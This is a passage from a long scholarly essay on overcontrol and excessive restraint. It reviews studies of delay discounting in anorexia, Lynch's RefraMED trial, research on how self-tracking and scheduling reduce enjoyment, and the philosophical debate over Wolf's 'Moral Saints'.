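*Intact delay discounting but more optimal reward‐based decisions in anorexia nervosa* (Bernardoni, King and colleagues, 2026), the Dresden group's latest study, cites a meta-analysis that put the average difference in willingness to wait between people with anorexia and healthy people at 0.3 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person with anorexia would be more willing to wait than a randomly chosen healthy person only about 58% of the time. This difference is too small to explain an illness in which people resist hunger for years.

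A more basic limitation is that these tests measure patience rather than hyperopia. The later reward is always larger, and anyone who can spare the $24 should probably wait four weeks for an extra 50%. To detect hyperopia, researchers would need a task in which waiting is sometimes a mistake.

Bernardoni and colleagues used such a task, although for a different reason. In a computer game, 80 underweight patients and 80 healthy people of the same age sent a figure to collect one of two coins, a small one nearby or a larger one further away. They had to wait while the figure walked, and they kept the money. Because the game had a time limit, walking to a distant coin left less time to collect others. For example, a 2-cent coin two squares away took 2.6 seconds to collect, or about 0.77 cents a second, while a 4-cent coin six squares away took 7.8 seconds, or about 0.51 cents a second.

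The two groups had similar discount rates, but the patients' odds of choosing the nearer coin were 13% higher overall and 23% higher when the nearer coin was the better choice. The groups did not differ when the distant coin was better. The patients did not walk to distant coins too often, as they should have if people with anorexia had a general urge to put off rewards.

Bernardoni and colleagues suggest that patients may mind effort less than other people do, or even find it rewarding, since nearer coins meant more decisions and less rest. They link this to a theory that repeated hard work gradually becomes pleasant in itself, while rest starts to cause guilt. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because patients completed only about four more rounds than healthy people, out of an average of 143. The longest waits were only about 20 seconds, so the results cannot rule out unusual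 patience over weeks or years. With 80 people in each group, the study had only a 60% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

Even real differences in discounting may reflect time perception rather than self-control. *The Perception of Time Is Underestimated in Adolescents With Anorexia Nervosa* reports that adolescents with the disorder underestimate time. If four weeks felt like three to the person with k = 0.15, the later $36 would be worth $36/1.45 = $24.83 to them, and they would wait without being any better at resisting temptation. However, people who misjudge time in a laboratory may not misjudge a month.

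### Willpower or habit

According to the habit account, people with anorexia no longer need willpower to restrict their eating, so they are not repeatedly resisting a strong temptation for the sake of a goal. On this view, putting off eating brings some reward at first, and each repetition strengthens the pattern until it becomes automatic. Starvation may then make the habit stronger. Steinglass and the psychiatrist Timothy Walsh proposed a role for habit in anorexia in 2006, and Decker and colleagues use the idea to interpret their results.

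The two accounts predict different results on the money task. If patients wait through willpower, which takes effort, they should be slower when they choose to wait and should show more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in deliberate self-control. If waiting has become their default, they should be slower when they take the money early.

Decker and colleagues expected to find extra prefrontal activity but did not. The clearest difference between the groups was in the striatum, which helps process rewards. On admission, patients also took longer to choose the earlier sum than the later one, and this reversed after treatment. Both findings fit the habit account better than the willpower account.

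Neither finding shows whether patients choose the later sum from habit or because they value it more, since either would make the choice easy for people who strongly prefer to wait. When the researchers allowed for how close each choice was, the change in response times was no longer statistically significant, and some of the differences in brain activity disappeared. The brain scans covered only 26 patients, and a reluctance to take money early may have little to do with how patients behave at meals. Decker and colleagues call their interpretation speculative and note that nobody had yet tested whether delaying rewards becomes a habit in anorexia.

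If the habit account is right, restraint can continue after the reason for it has gone. This differs from Ainslie's personal rules, which a person keeps for fear of what a lapse would mean. Someone might say they restrict their food to reach a goal that once guided their eating but no longer does. Praising their willpower would then mistake the cause as well as endanger them, and urging them to relax their standards might change little. They would need to practise a different response until it became familiar.

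### Lynch's theory of overcontrol

The clinical psychologist Thomas Lynch thinks overcontrol underlies several seemingly unrelated disorders, including obsessive-compulsive personality disorder and many cases of long-lasting depression. *Refractory depression* (Lynch, Hempel and colleagues, 2020) describes overcontrolled people as rigid in thought and behaviour and eager to control their surroundings. They show little emotion, have limited contact with others and keep their distance in close relationships because they mistrust people or fear criticism.

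Lynch's theory is mainly about loneliness. An overcontrolled person who sits through a friend's bad news with a blank face may care a great deal, but the friend cannot tell and confides in someone else next time. Over the years the overcontrolled person becomes isolated and then depressed. Jack Block's account of ego-control also links excessive inhibition with emotional flatness and the needless postponement of pleasure, but for Lynch the central problem is what people signal to others.

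Overcontrolled people tolerate distress, wait for rewards and seldom make scenes. As a result, according to Lynch and colleagues, they are less likely to seek treatment and others are less likely to notice their problems. An employer, for example, may see only that they are reliable.

Lynch's treatment, radically open dialectical behaviour therapy, teaches people to be more flexible, express emotion and form closer bonds. It developed out of dialectical behaviour therapy, which clinicians use for people with unstable emotions and impulsive behaviour. Those people may need to learn restraint, but overcontrolled people already have plenty, and more could harm them.

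### The RefraMED trial

Lynch and colleagues tested the therapy in RefraMED, a randomized trial in England and Wales. The 250 participants had depression that had lasted at least two years or had come back repeatedly and not responded to medication. All could have the usual treatment, including antidepressants. The researchers assigned 162 to the new therapy as well, with 29 individual sessions and 27 classes over about six months. Assessors who were not supposed to know who had received it then rated everyone's depression.

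The researchers chose the difference at 12 months as their main outcome and decided in advance that a difference of two points on the depression scale would matter to patients.

| Time since the start | Advantage of the therapy, in points (95% confidence interval) | Partial remission with the therapy | Partial remission with usual treatment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.4 (0.9 to 9.9) | 23% | 6% |
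| 12 months | 2.2 (−2.3 to 6.6) | 26% | 22% |
| 18 months | 1.7 (−2.8 to 6.2) | 33% | 24% |

The therapy group was clearly less depressed at seven months, just after treatment ended, but the difference at 12 months was not statistically significant, so the trial failed on its main outcome. People who had received the therapy kept their gains, but the others caught up. The 12-month result is compatible with anything from a substantial lasting benefit to slight harm, partly because the researchers recruited fewer people than planned and some therapists did much better than others. In an analysis the researchers added later, the probability that the therapy was at least slightly better at 12 months was about 85% (odds of 5.5 to 1).

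The benefit at seven months may not have come from anything specific to overcontrol. The sessions and classes totaled about 97 hours, and people in the therapy group attended roughly three quarters of them. That much time with attentive therapists and other patients might help many lonely, depressed people. A trial against a different therapy of the same length could distinguish between the two explanations.

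The results for Lynch's theory are also mixed. The therapy group reported more psychological flexibility than the others, and this advantage grew from about 0.5 standard deviations at seven months to 0.8 at 18 months. Their advantage in handling emotions also lasted. If rigidity was keeping people depressed, we would expect the difference in depression to last too, but it shrank. The groups also did not differ significantly in how much support people felt they had from others, although loneliness is central to the theory. The entry criteria excluded people with certain other conditions, such as impulsive personality disorders, but did not require participants to be overcontrolled, so some may not have had the problem that the therapy treats.

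The therapy group also had eight serious adverse events, including two overdoses, that the researchers judged possibly or probably related to the therapy. The other group had none. Therapists saw their patients twice a week and asked about self-harm, while the researchers saw the other participants only at three follow-up interviews and may have missed similar events. Lynch and colleagues think this explains the imbalance, which is plausible, but the trial cannot confirm it.

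Two earlier pilot trials of a similar therapy found larger benefits at the end of treatment than RefraMED was designed to detect. None of the three trials was for anorexia, and Lynch and colleagues recommend testing the therapy for eating disorders and overcontrolled personality disorders.

### Clinical overcontrol and everyday hyperopia

Pinto and colleagues see impulsiveness and overcontrol as opposite ends of one continuum, with psychiatric problems at both. If they are right, a person who can never take a day off might have a mild form of the overcontrol seen in obsessive-compulsive personality disorder. Mo and colleagues cite a study that fits this view, in which children with high self-control reported more problems of the kind that includes depression, but they found the opposite in their own survey of students.

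Kivetz and Simonson's participants also differ from these patients. The women who chose a spa treatment over cash knew they tended to deny themselves pleasures. A person who thinks their restraint is right has no reason to commit to a spa treatment in advance.

Hyperopia and anorexia may also differ in how they relate to attitudes to the future. *Willing to wait* links symptoms of anorexia with a stronger orientation towards the future, whereas the most hyperopic students in Hietanen's Finnish survey tended to feel less connected to their future selves. These are different measures, so the contrast is only suggestive. But if hyperopia and anorexia both came from caring too much about the future, one would expect the most hyperopic students to feel more connected to their future selves.

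Decker and colleagues' findings also count against a simple continuum. If their patients' unusual patience had come from an extreme level of an ordinary trait, it should have lasted after they regained weight, but it did not. Hyperopia and clinical overcontrol may still share causes, such as perfectionism or a fear of losing control. A direct test would be to give patients Haws and Poynor's hyperopia questionnaire and compare their answers and money choices with those of hyperopic people who have no disorder. Until such evidence exists, there is no good reason to regard someone who keeps cancelling holidays as mildly ill, or to expect that advice that helps that person will also help someone with anorexia.

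### Restraint that people endorse

NEJM Journal Watch describes the thoughts and behaviour in obsessive-compulsive personality disorder as ego-syntonic, which means that people experience them as their own and consistent with their values. People with anorexia may defend their restriction in the same way, though not all do, and the same person may defend it on some days and want badly to be free of it on others.

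People who endorse their own harmful restraint don't show the usual signs of a mistake, such as reversed preferences or regret. Suppose a man with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder values a fourth rewrite of a report at 14 and his daughter's school play at 12. He plans a month ahead to work on the night of the play, does so, and does not regret it later. Because his preferences never reverse, his choice is right by O'Donoghue and Rabin's measure of welfare. His stable preferences and lack of regret are also what we would see in someone who loves their work and is right to do it.

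Suppose that no reader will notice the changes and that the rewrite is worth 2. His mistake is valuing it at 14, and comparing his plans with his impulses cannot reveal this, because both contain the same mistake. If a friend, a budgeting app or an AI assistant asked him what he wanted, he would answer clearly and sincerely, and acting on his answer would lead them to help him miss the play.

Calm reflection does not necessarily help either. Someone with anorexia may explain their reasons calmly, but those reasons may depend on the intense fear and distorted view of their body that are part of the illness. Undernourishment may also affect how they weigh the present against the future. Decker and colleagues found that patients made different choices about money after regaining weight. This does not show that the patients' values had changed, but it is a reason not to treat what someone wants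 while starving as final.

Treating every defence of restraint as a symptom would be just as wrong. A devoted scientist could not then show that they are well, because the better they explained their choices, the more ill they would seem. A helper needs evidence that does not depend on whether the person approves of their own behaviour. Pinto and colleagues found that people with the personality disorder had a poorer quality of life and more difficulty in their work and relationships. A person can recognize these problems even if they are proud of their standards.

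The man with the report might therefore be willing to check whether anyone noticed his last three rewrites, or to ask his daughter whether she minded his absence. He can do both without first agreeing that he is too controlled. Anorexia is different because the danger is physical and can be urgent. A friend who suspects it should help the person see a doctor, even if the person calmly says nothing is wrong.

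## What measuring and scheduling do to enjoyment

People who take time off do not always enjoy it much. Someone may leave work early for a walk, then keep checking a step counter and cut short a chat with a neighbour to reach 10,000 steps before dinner. They have allowed themselves the walk, but they may enjoy it less than they would without the counter.

### Etkin's experiments

The marketing researcher Jordan Etkin tested whether measuring an activity makes it less enjoyable in six experiments, published in 2016 as *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*. *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes all six. In the first, 105 students coloured simple shapes for ten minutes. Those who were given a running count of the shapes they had finished coloured more than the others, but they were less creative and enjoyed it less.

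The next two experiments were about walking. In the first, Etkin offered a pedometer to some of 95 students, and all but four accepted. These students had to check their steps regularly during the day. The others wore a pedometer with its display taped over and thought they were testing how comfortable it was. Students who could see their steps walked further but enjoyed walking less. In the second, with 100 people, Etkin told some to check their steps only if they wanted to, and 71% of them did so regularly. Again, people who could see their steps walked further and enjoyed it less. Walking also felt more like work to them, and by the evening they were less happy and less satisfied.

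Etkin concludes that measurement harms the people who choose it. But agreeing to wear a free pedometer for a day is a weak sort of choice, and we can infer little from it about people who buy one to get fitter.

The last three experiments used reading. Of 310 people who read for eight minutes, those who could see how many pages they had read enjoyed it less, unless Etkin had first described the reading as useful and educational. In the next experiment, 236 people read for eight minutes and then for two more without a page count. Those who had seen a count earlier read less in the extra two minutes. Some participants had to remember an eight-digit number during the first eight minutes. They read less but enjoyed it just as much, so distraction alone does not explain why page counts reduced enjoyment. In the last experiment, 66 people read for eight minutes and could then continue. Those who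 could check their page count read more in the eight minutes but were less likely to continue. They may have had enough after reading more, but that would not explain why page counts made reading less enjoyable in the earlier experiment.

Etkin's explanation is that measuring an activity draws attention to how much people do, which makes a pleasure feel like work. The idea comes from research on rewards. In a 1973 experiment, Mark Lepper and colleagues promised a certificate for drawing to some nursery-school children who already liked to draw. These children later drew less in their free time than children who had expected no reward. The usual interpretation is that they had come to see drawing as something they did for the certificate. Etkin's participants got nothing for a high count, so measurement alone may have this effect.

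Flora and Brown (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, object that Etkin paid people to take part, that most of the activities lasted ten minutes or less, and that the groups' scores overlapped heavily. Payment cannot explain the results, because Etkin paid both groups. Overlap is normal in psychology. In several cases the spread of scores within each group (the standard deviation) was more than twice the difference between the groups' averages. If it was exactly twice, then about 64% of the time a randomly chosen person without a count would enjoy the activity more than a randomly chosen person with one. The short duration is a better objection, because one day with a pedometer cannot show whether the effect lasts after the novelty wears off.

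### Leisure by appointment

Scheduling a leisure activity can also make it feel like work. Tonietto and Malkoc (2016) report 13 studies of this in *The Calendar Mindset*. In one, 68 students imagined going for frozen yogurt with a friend. Those who imagined arranging it two days ahead gave it an average of 4.03 out of 9 for feeling like a chore, compared with 2.85 for those who imagined bumping into the friend and going straight away. The effect also appeared in a study that used an empty calendar and in one where people imagined going to a film alone, so a busy week or obligation to a friend cannot fully explain it.

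The researchers think that fixed times stop leisure from flowing freely. In another imagined outing, an unplanned trip to a forest felt more like work when it was divided into time slots (3.33, against 2.30 without them). It then felt about as much like work as a trip planned the day before. Scheduling made no significant difference to how people felt about getting a car washed, which already felt like a chore.

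The remedy they tested is rough scheduling, in which people agree to do something without setting an exact time. For instance, two friends might plan to get frozen yogurt sometime between a class and a meeting.

| Measure | Set time | Rough plan | Unplanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking forward to frozen yogurt (imagined) | 4.92 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Enjoyment of a funny video, out of 7 | 5.43 | not tested | 5.83 |
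| Enjoyment of a coffee break, out of 9 | 6.48 | 7.57 | not tested |

In the first row, people with a rough plan were about as keen as people with no plan. This suggests that fixed times reduce the pleasure of looking forward to something, not that spontaneity adds to it.

The coffee break is the most realistic test. The researchers gave each of 148 students revising for exams a ticket for free coffee and a cookie. Some chose a time, which the researchers wrote on the ticket, and the others could come at any point in a two-hour window. Students with the two-hour window enjoyed the break more, but only 26% of them came, compared with 49% of those with a set time. They may also have enjoyed it more because only the keenest bothered to come without a set time. The two groups had been studying for about the same number of hours, but the researchers did not measure how much they had wanted a break.

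Even if rough scheduling makes breaks more enjoyable, it may produce less enjoyment overall. Suppose each point above the bottom of the scale is one unit of enjoyment and a missed break is worth nothing. A ticket with a set time then produced 0.493 × 5.48 = 2.7 units on average, and a rough one produced 0.259 × 6.57 = 1.7. People who reliably take their breaks would do better with a rough plan, but those who tend to work through them may need a set time, just as some academics need a non-refundable holiday. Tonietto and Malkoc do not advise giving up calendars, and they doubt that scheduling would spoil a holiday lasting several days.

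### Leisure as a waste of time

Leisure can feel like work even when it isn't measured or scheduled, because some people already see it as a waste of time. In *Viewing leisure as wasteful undermines enjoyment*, Tonietto, Malkoc and colleagues (2021) asked 302 people how much they had enjoyed Halloween, on a scale from 0 to 100, and then how far they agreed with statements such as "Time spent on leisure activities is often wasted time". Among people who had done something purely for fun, such as going to a party, enjoyment was 3.6 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the belief that leisure is wasteful. The belief was not significantly related to enjoyment among those who had done something with more of a purpose, such as taking children trick-or-treating.

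In a second study, of 199 students, those who saw leisure as wasteful enjoyed purely pleasurable activities slightly less (a correlation of −0.16). They were also more depressed (0.33) and anxious (0.39). Lost enjoyment is unlikely to explain much of this. Even if the whole correlation between enjoyment and depression (−0.24) exists because enjoying leisure less causes depression, lost enjoyment would account for only about 0.16 × 0.24 = 0.04 of the 0.33. Depressed people may also come to see leisure as pointless because they no longer enjoy it.

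To test whether the belief that leisure is wasteful itself reduces enjoyment, the researchers had 458 students read a made-up newspaper article and then take a break to watch a funny cat video. Students who had read about coffee makers rated their enjoyment at 63.8 out of 100 on average. Those who had read that leisure is wasteful averaged 55.1, and those who had read that it is unproductive averaged 53.9. An article describing leisure as productive did not raise enjoyment, which averaged 63.0. Because the critical articles might have led students to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted, the researchers ran another experiment with an article that called leisure wasteful but praised it for that reason. Enjoyment still fell, from 67.1 to 59.2.

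Tonietto and colleagues point out that people who see leisure as wasteful may not regret missing it, because they would have enjoyed it less. Avoiding it might then be sensible, but only if we take their belief as given. Someone who enjoys parties less only because they wrongly think of them as wasted time may be better off changing their mind than staying at home. The experiments do not show how to do that, since a short article could reduce people's enjoyment but not increase it.

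Other people take plenty of leisure but want to feel they have accomplished something with it. In a 2011 article, *Productivity Orientation and the Consumption of Collectable Experiences*, Keinan and Kivetz argued that the wish to use time productively leads people to collect unusual experiences. They may choose a night in a freezing ice hotel over a beach holiday that they expect to enjoy more, because it lets them tick an experience off a list. They are not refusing pleasure out of duty, but they give some up for a similar reason. Some of them may get enough lasting satisfaction from the memory to make the choice worthwhile.

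In a later paper, Malkoc and Tonietto contrast trying to get as much done as possible with trying to make each activity as satisfying as possible, according to the World Economic Forum's *Scheduling less could help to make you happy. Here's why*. A tourist who sees nine sights in a day has done well by the first standard, but might have had a better day with three.

### When tracking helps

Trackers often make people more active. Live Science's *Counting Steps* mentions a 2015 study in which trackers raised older women's activity over four months. *Deconstructing gamification* reports a field study in which people walked more than before when they used an app that measured their walking and showed progress towards a daily goal. In *Does your health really benefit from using a self-tracking device?*, Stiglbauer, Weber and Batinic (2019) randomly assigned people to wear a fitness tracker for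 two weeks or join a waiting list. Those with a tracker felt slightly healthier and had a slightly greater sense of accomplishment. They knew they were wearing one, so part of the gain may come from expecting it to work.

Jain, Pradhan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-quantification and consumer well-being*, combined 31 results from 14,578 people and found a small positive correlation between self-tracking and well-being (0.15), but the results varied widely. Their figures imply a correlation of about 0.22 among non-students and −0.10 among students. Five of Etkin's six experiments used students. The figures also imply a correlation of 0.19 in surveys and −0.03 in experiments, although this difference was not statistically significant.

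Surveys may make tracking look better than it is. In *Exercise or lie down?*, Cai and Li (2024) found higher well-being among people who used fitness apps more, but their 1,452 participants came from online groups of fitness enthusiasts. Keen exercisers may use the apps more and also feel better because they exercise. By contrast, Jain and colleagues found that people who tracked themselves more tended to worry more about their bodies (0.51), though people with such worries may also be more likely to start tracking.

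Whether a count spoils an activity seems to depend partly on why the person is doing it. According to Stiglbauer and colleagues, Etkin found that page counts did no harm when the reading was supposed to be useful, and increased enjoyment when the aim was to read as much as possible. Readers with that last aim can use the count to see how well they are doing, but the number of pages is irrelevant to someone reading a novel for pleasure.

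A count can also be satisfying when it tells people something about their ability. In *Self-tracking in effortful activities*, Jin, Halvari and colleagues (2020) argue that colouring simple shapes is too easy to reveal much about ability. In three experiments with harder tasks, such as solving riddles, tracking increased women's enjoyment more than men's. The researchers suggest that women are more likely to underestimate themselves, so a rising score reassures them. In support of this, the benefit shrank when the researchers led women to overestimate their abilities.

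Flora and Brown surveyed 34 keen cyclists and triathletes, 32 of whom used a bike computer. On average, they said it made cycling more enjoyable (4.9 out of 7 in one group and 6.0 in the other, where 4 was neutral). These people had cycled for pleasure for years, so measurement does not always ruin something people love. However, the survey was done at a training camp and a triathlon club, so it would have missed anyone who gave up because measurement made cycling less fun. Many cyclists also enjoy getting faster.

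The evidence is less clear on how much choosing one's own goals matters. Jain and colleagues expected tracking to do less good when researchers had set the goal, but found no significant difference, perhaps because participants also had private goals. *Friend or foe* offers some support for the idea that choosing helps. Trackers with human-like features made wearers feel less autonomous and so less motivated to look after their health, but the harm was smaller if people could customize the device, for instance by setting their own goal.

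A tracker might help someone who finds it hard to justify leisure. They may feel able to take a long walk if it counts as exercise, and they may enjoy it more if they would never have seen it as pure pleasure anyway. But they might then stop taking walks that don't count as exercise.

### What the record leaves out

Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024) found in *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification* that people prefer to track things they consider important and within their control. Steps, pages and hours of work are easy to control. Enjoyment is important too, but people cannot simply decide to have more of it, and a device cannot count it as it counts steps. Someone who tracks everything else will therefore have a detailed record of what they did but almost no record of whether they liked it.

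Suppose a half-hour evening walk gives someone 6 units of enjoyment and 4 units of later health benefit. With a step counter, they walk for 40 minutes, which raises the health benefit to 5 but lowers the enjoyment to 4. The total falls from 10 to 9, while the record shows a third more walking. Anyone judging by the record, including an AI assistant with access to it, would conclude that the counter was helping. But it would help someone who would otherwise have stayed on the sofa, because they would gain 9 units instead of none.

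An app could ask people to rate their enjoyment, though the rating might become one more score to improve. A simpler test is for walkers to leave the step counter at home for a couple of weeks. Those who still go out and enjoy their walks more are probably better off without it, while those who stop going should probably put it back on.

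## Moral saints and the cost of too much virtue

Someone who judges every walk by its step count may enjoy walking less. Other people judge every free hour by how much good they could have done with it, a standard that is harder to dismiss because the hour might have helped someone who was hungry or ill. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can be too devoted to doing good, and much of the debate responds to Susan Wolf's *Moral Saints* (1982).

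### Wolf's argument

Wolf defines a moral saint as a person whose every action is as morally good as possible. Wolf doesn't know whether there are any, but is glad not to be one. The argument has five steps:

1. A commitment to improving the welfare of others, or of society, dominates a moral saint's life.
2. This leaves saints no room to develop other interests and talents for their own sake.
3. Some of those interests and talents are valuable, and a life with none of them seems barren.
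4. It is therefore at least as good for a person to aim at some other ideal, such as being a fine musician who is also decent, as to aim at sainthood.
5. So sainthood is not an ideal that everyone ought to aspire to, and it is not always better to be morally better.

The second step is partly about time. People who spend all their hours feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam cannot also read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve their backhand. Other interests conflict with sainthood more directly. Wolf sees no way to justify the work of making a duck pâté in pastry when the same effort could help someone in need. A saint always needs such a justification, though most keen cooks never look for one. A saint may play golf if a good game will secure a big donation, but cannot take it up just for enjoyment.

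Wolf imagines two kinds of moral saint. The Loving Saint finds happiness in other people's happiness and gladly gives up a fishing trip or a hot fudge sundae. The Rational Saint wants the fishing trip as much as anyone, but gives it up out of duty and feels the loss. Wolf suspects that the Loving Saint never really loved fishing, and that the Rational Saint suffers from self-hatred or a fear of damnation.

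Wolf's complaint about moral saints goes beyond one-sidedness, because she thinks they differ from other one-sided people, such as Olympic swimmers. A swimmer accepts giving up a great deal for the thing she wants most. Someone who wants to be as good as possible gives that desire authority over all the rest, and keeps other interests only if they pass a moral test.

The fourth step is the hardest to defend. Wolf grants that Mother Teresa was a morally better person than Jane Austen, but thinks it is as rational and as good to take Austen as a role model. Wolf relies on what people admire on reflection, which gives readers who disagree little reason to change their minds. People may also dislike saints merely because saints remind them of their own failings. Wolf accepts that this explains some of the dislike, but replies that people ought to admire wit, grace and skill, whether or not they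 do.

Impartialists, who think that everyone's good counts equally when deciding what to do, can answer that a life may be unattractive and still be required. Wolf agrees that her argument should not persuade a utilitarian, who judges actions by how much happiness they produce. A richer life might make a person and their neighbours a little happier, but full-time work for the sick and the starving could do vastly more good. Wolf leaves the moral theories as they are and denies that they alone settle how to live. This does not refute the impartialists, because the two sides disagree about whether moral reasons always outweigh other reasons, and showing that every saint is dull would not settle that.

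### Ground projects and acting from duty

The philosopher Bernard Williams had already argued that moral theories can cut people off from what matters most to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to avoid this. Williams used the term "ground project" for a commitment that gives a person's life meaning and gives them a reason to go on living. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* points out that such a project may be altruistic or even require self-sacrifice. A doctor who lives for her patients therefore already has a ground project, and Williams gives her no reason to develop interests outside her work.

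In one of Williams's examples, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, hears of a job developing them. If he turns it down, someone keener will take it and make faster progress, so a utilitarian should tell him to accept. Some philosophers read the example as an objection that impartial morality is too demanding. In a master's thesis, Marshall (2025) argues that this misses the point, because Williams's characters can keep their relationships and satisfy many of their desires. George would have a salary and time for his family, but he would have to ignore the reasons that come from his own convictions.

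In the best-known example from *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* (Stocker, 1976), you are bored in hospital and a friend visits. When you thank the friend, they explain, sincerely, that it was their duty to come. The visit still cheered you up, but you had thought the friend came because of you. Stocker argues that people who acted only on the motives modern ethical theories supply would miss much that is valuable, including love and friendship. If they act from affection instead, their motives no longer match the theory they believe in, and Stocker's title refers to this split.

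Stocker's example shows that people who act only from duty can also disappoint those they are trying to help. A patient with no other visitors would probably still rather see a friend who came out of duty than see nobody.

### Real saints

Adams (1984), in *Saints*, objects that real saints are nothing like the imaginary ones Wolf describes. Francis of Assisi was eccentric, Gandhi offended people by telling the truth, and people would hardly have left everything to follow either of them if they had been dull. Adams traces Wolf's mistake to "a fundamental error" in her definition, the assumption that the best possible person must make every action as good as possible. On that view, only a morally imperfect person would take a half-hour nap when they could spend the time on something praiseworthy.

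Albert Schweitzer kept a piano at his mission hospital in Africa and played it even before he realized that keeping up his playing would help him raise money. He could probably have done something morally better with that time, but Adams thinks this is no reason to deny that he was a saint.

Adams's explanation is religious. Wolf's saints face endless needs with only their own time and strength, whereas real saints trust that God's goodness is more than enough, so they can leave some things undone. If God cares about beauty as well as justice, a composer such as Bach might be a saint too. Adams agrees with Wolf that morality, understood as concern for other people, is too narrow to deserve total devotion, and thinks only God deserves it. Adams's explanation will not help an atheist who volunteers every evening, and Carbonell (2009), in *What Moral Saints Look Like*, points out that a religious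 saint need not be a moral one.

Carbonell offers Paul Farmer as a counter-example that does not depend on religion. Farmer, a doctor who died in 2022, co-founded Partners in Health, a charity that treats some of the world's poorest patients. Carbonell draws on Tracy Kidder's 2003 book about him, in which Farmer takes no salary, sleeps no more than four hours a night and walks for hours to reach patients in rural Haiti. He is also sarcastic and good company. When a patient pays him with unpasteurized milk in a dirty bottle, he thanks her warmly, then tells Kidder he can't wait to drink it. He does not always look for the most efficient way to help, either. One Christmas he gift-wraps a six-pack of beer for a homeless alcoholic patient.

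According to Carbonell, Wolf's saint is irritating because the saint cares only about being moral. Such a person would treat patients as a means to that end, and might be more interested in looking good than in whether anyone recovered. Farmer, by contrast, cared about curing tuberculosis and about the people who had it. Carbonell allows that the thought of doing right can still be useful, for instance when sympathy runs out or when someone is fighting an injustice.

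Farmer's example shows that extreme devotion need not make a person dull, but it is weaker evidence that such a life is good for the person who leads it. Carbonell thinks Farmer flourished, but also describes him as chronically unsatisfied. The evidence also comes from an admiring book about a man whose charm helped make him famous, and equally devoted people who became exhausted and gave up are less likely to have a biographer. Farmer had few hobbies, as Wolf would predict, although his work brought him travel, languages and the study of other cultures.

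### Morality in the background

Saints might avoid many of these problems if they did not think about morality all the time. *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) develops this idea for consequentialism, the family of theories (including utilitarianism) that judge actions by their results.

Railton compares two husbands. John says he looks after his wife, Anne, because people should help where they are well placed to, and he knows her needs better than anyone. Anne might be hurt to hear it. Juan says he does things for his wife, Linda, because he loves her. He gives a broader reason only when a friend asks about needier people, saying that close relationships make the world better and that people who try to save it alone tend to burn out.

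Juan takes morality as seriously as John does, but it isn't normally his reason for acting. He would change how he lived if he came to think it morally indefensible. Railton calls someone like this a sophisticated consequentialist, who wants their life to do as much good as possible and accepts that constant calculation may get in the way. A tennis player who is obsessed with winning may similarly win more by becoming absorbed in the game.

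In Railton's example, Juan pays for an extra trip to see Linda because she is feeling low. He could have done more good by giving the fare to help dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says the trip was wrong, in the sense that a better act was available. But a man who could have stayed at home and written the cheque would have to be less devoted to Linda, and he might grow cynical and do less good over his lifetime. Railton therefore concludes that Juan should have a character that sometimes leads him to do the wrong thing.

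Wolf had considered something similar. A utilitarian might set aside a little time for roses or literature to be a better helper, but would have to drop them whenever they stopped serving the general good. Wolf thinks an interest held on those terms is weak and peculiar. Railton replies that almost every commitment has conditions. Leaving a marriage that has become miserable does not mean that someone never loved their spouse.

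Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, reply that it matters under what condition Juan would leave Linda. She may accept that he would leave if she were cruel to him. She may feel differently about a husband who would leave as soon as he could do more good elsewhere, even if the thought never crosses his mind. *The Alienation Objection* describes another defence, in which wanting the best for everyone includes caring directly about each person. That would allow Juan to care about Linda for her own sake, but she would still be one of billions of people he cares about in this way.

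Carbonell uses Railton's distinction to argue against Wolf. Saints who had to justify every act would waste time deliberating and wear themselves out, so they would do less good than they could. Sensible saints would play golf on some Sundays without stopping to justify it, and would be much less tiresome. This is persuasive about how saints should think, but it does not establish how much leisure they may take. Suppose someone volunteers 60 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, and gives up after two years, having worked 6,000 hours. At 25 hours a week, they would have lasted ten years and worked 12,500 hours, so an impartialist should advise the shorter week. But if the same person could keep up 60 hours a week for five years, they would work 15,000 hours, and the impartialist should advise the longer week.

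Railton adds that how much people are morally required to do depends on what institutions already do. Where a government pays for good disaster relief, people who drop everything to help may get in the way. Supporting such institutions may therefore do more good than trying to save the world alone, and it leaves people more time for their own lives.

### A worse life or a poor ideal

Wolf mainly defends the claim that sainthood is a poor ideal, which is easily confused with the claim that a saint's life is worse for the saint. The argument is about which interests it would be good for a person to have, and Wolf says explicitly that having them may not benefit that person. Loving Saints get exactly what they want, yet Wolf thinks some parents would have reason to be sorry if their child became one.

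Only the claim that a saint's life is worse for the saint concerns the saint's considered interests. An aid worker who has no hobbies and has never missed them may fall short of Wolf's ideal without being hyperopic. Wolf's later book, *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), treats meaning as a separate dimension of a good life, and the aid worker's life may be very meaningful.

Rational Saints are harder to assess, because they give up things they still want. They might say that, after calm reflection, they would choose the same life again. In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) defends an approach on which it is good for people to realize the goals, activities and relationships with which they strongly and stably identify. A saint who identifies with helping others then seems to benefit from giving things up for them, which makes it hard to explain why this is a sacrifice.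 Raibley acknowledges that self-sacrifice is a problem for the approach and revises the approach in response.

What people want overall can differ from what they want for their own sake. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger may be right to do it and never regret it, even though the operation was not good for their health. Similarly, a Rational Saint can admit that their life is worse for them and still stand by it. They are not mistaken about their own interests, because they never claimed that their life served those interests.

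Moral saints can also be wrong about what their sacrifice achieves. Their endorsing it does not show that it is good for them, since people with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder may also endorse restraint that harms them. Someone who gives up every weekend to run a charity might check whether it would manage without them for one weekend.

### How devoted people fare

Psychologists have studied people who put others first, though few of those people live like Farmer. Vicki Helgeson and Heidi Fritz distinguish communion, or caring about others, from unmitigated communion, in which people focus on others and neglect themselves. Their questionnaire for unmitigated communion includes the statement "I always place the needs of others above my own."

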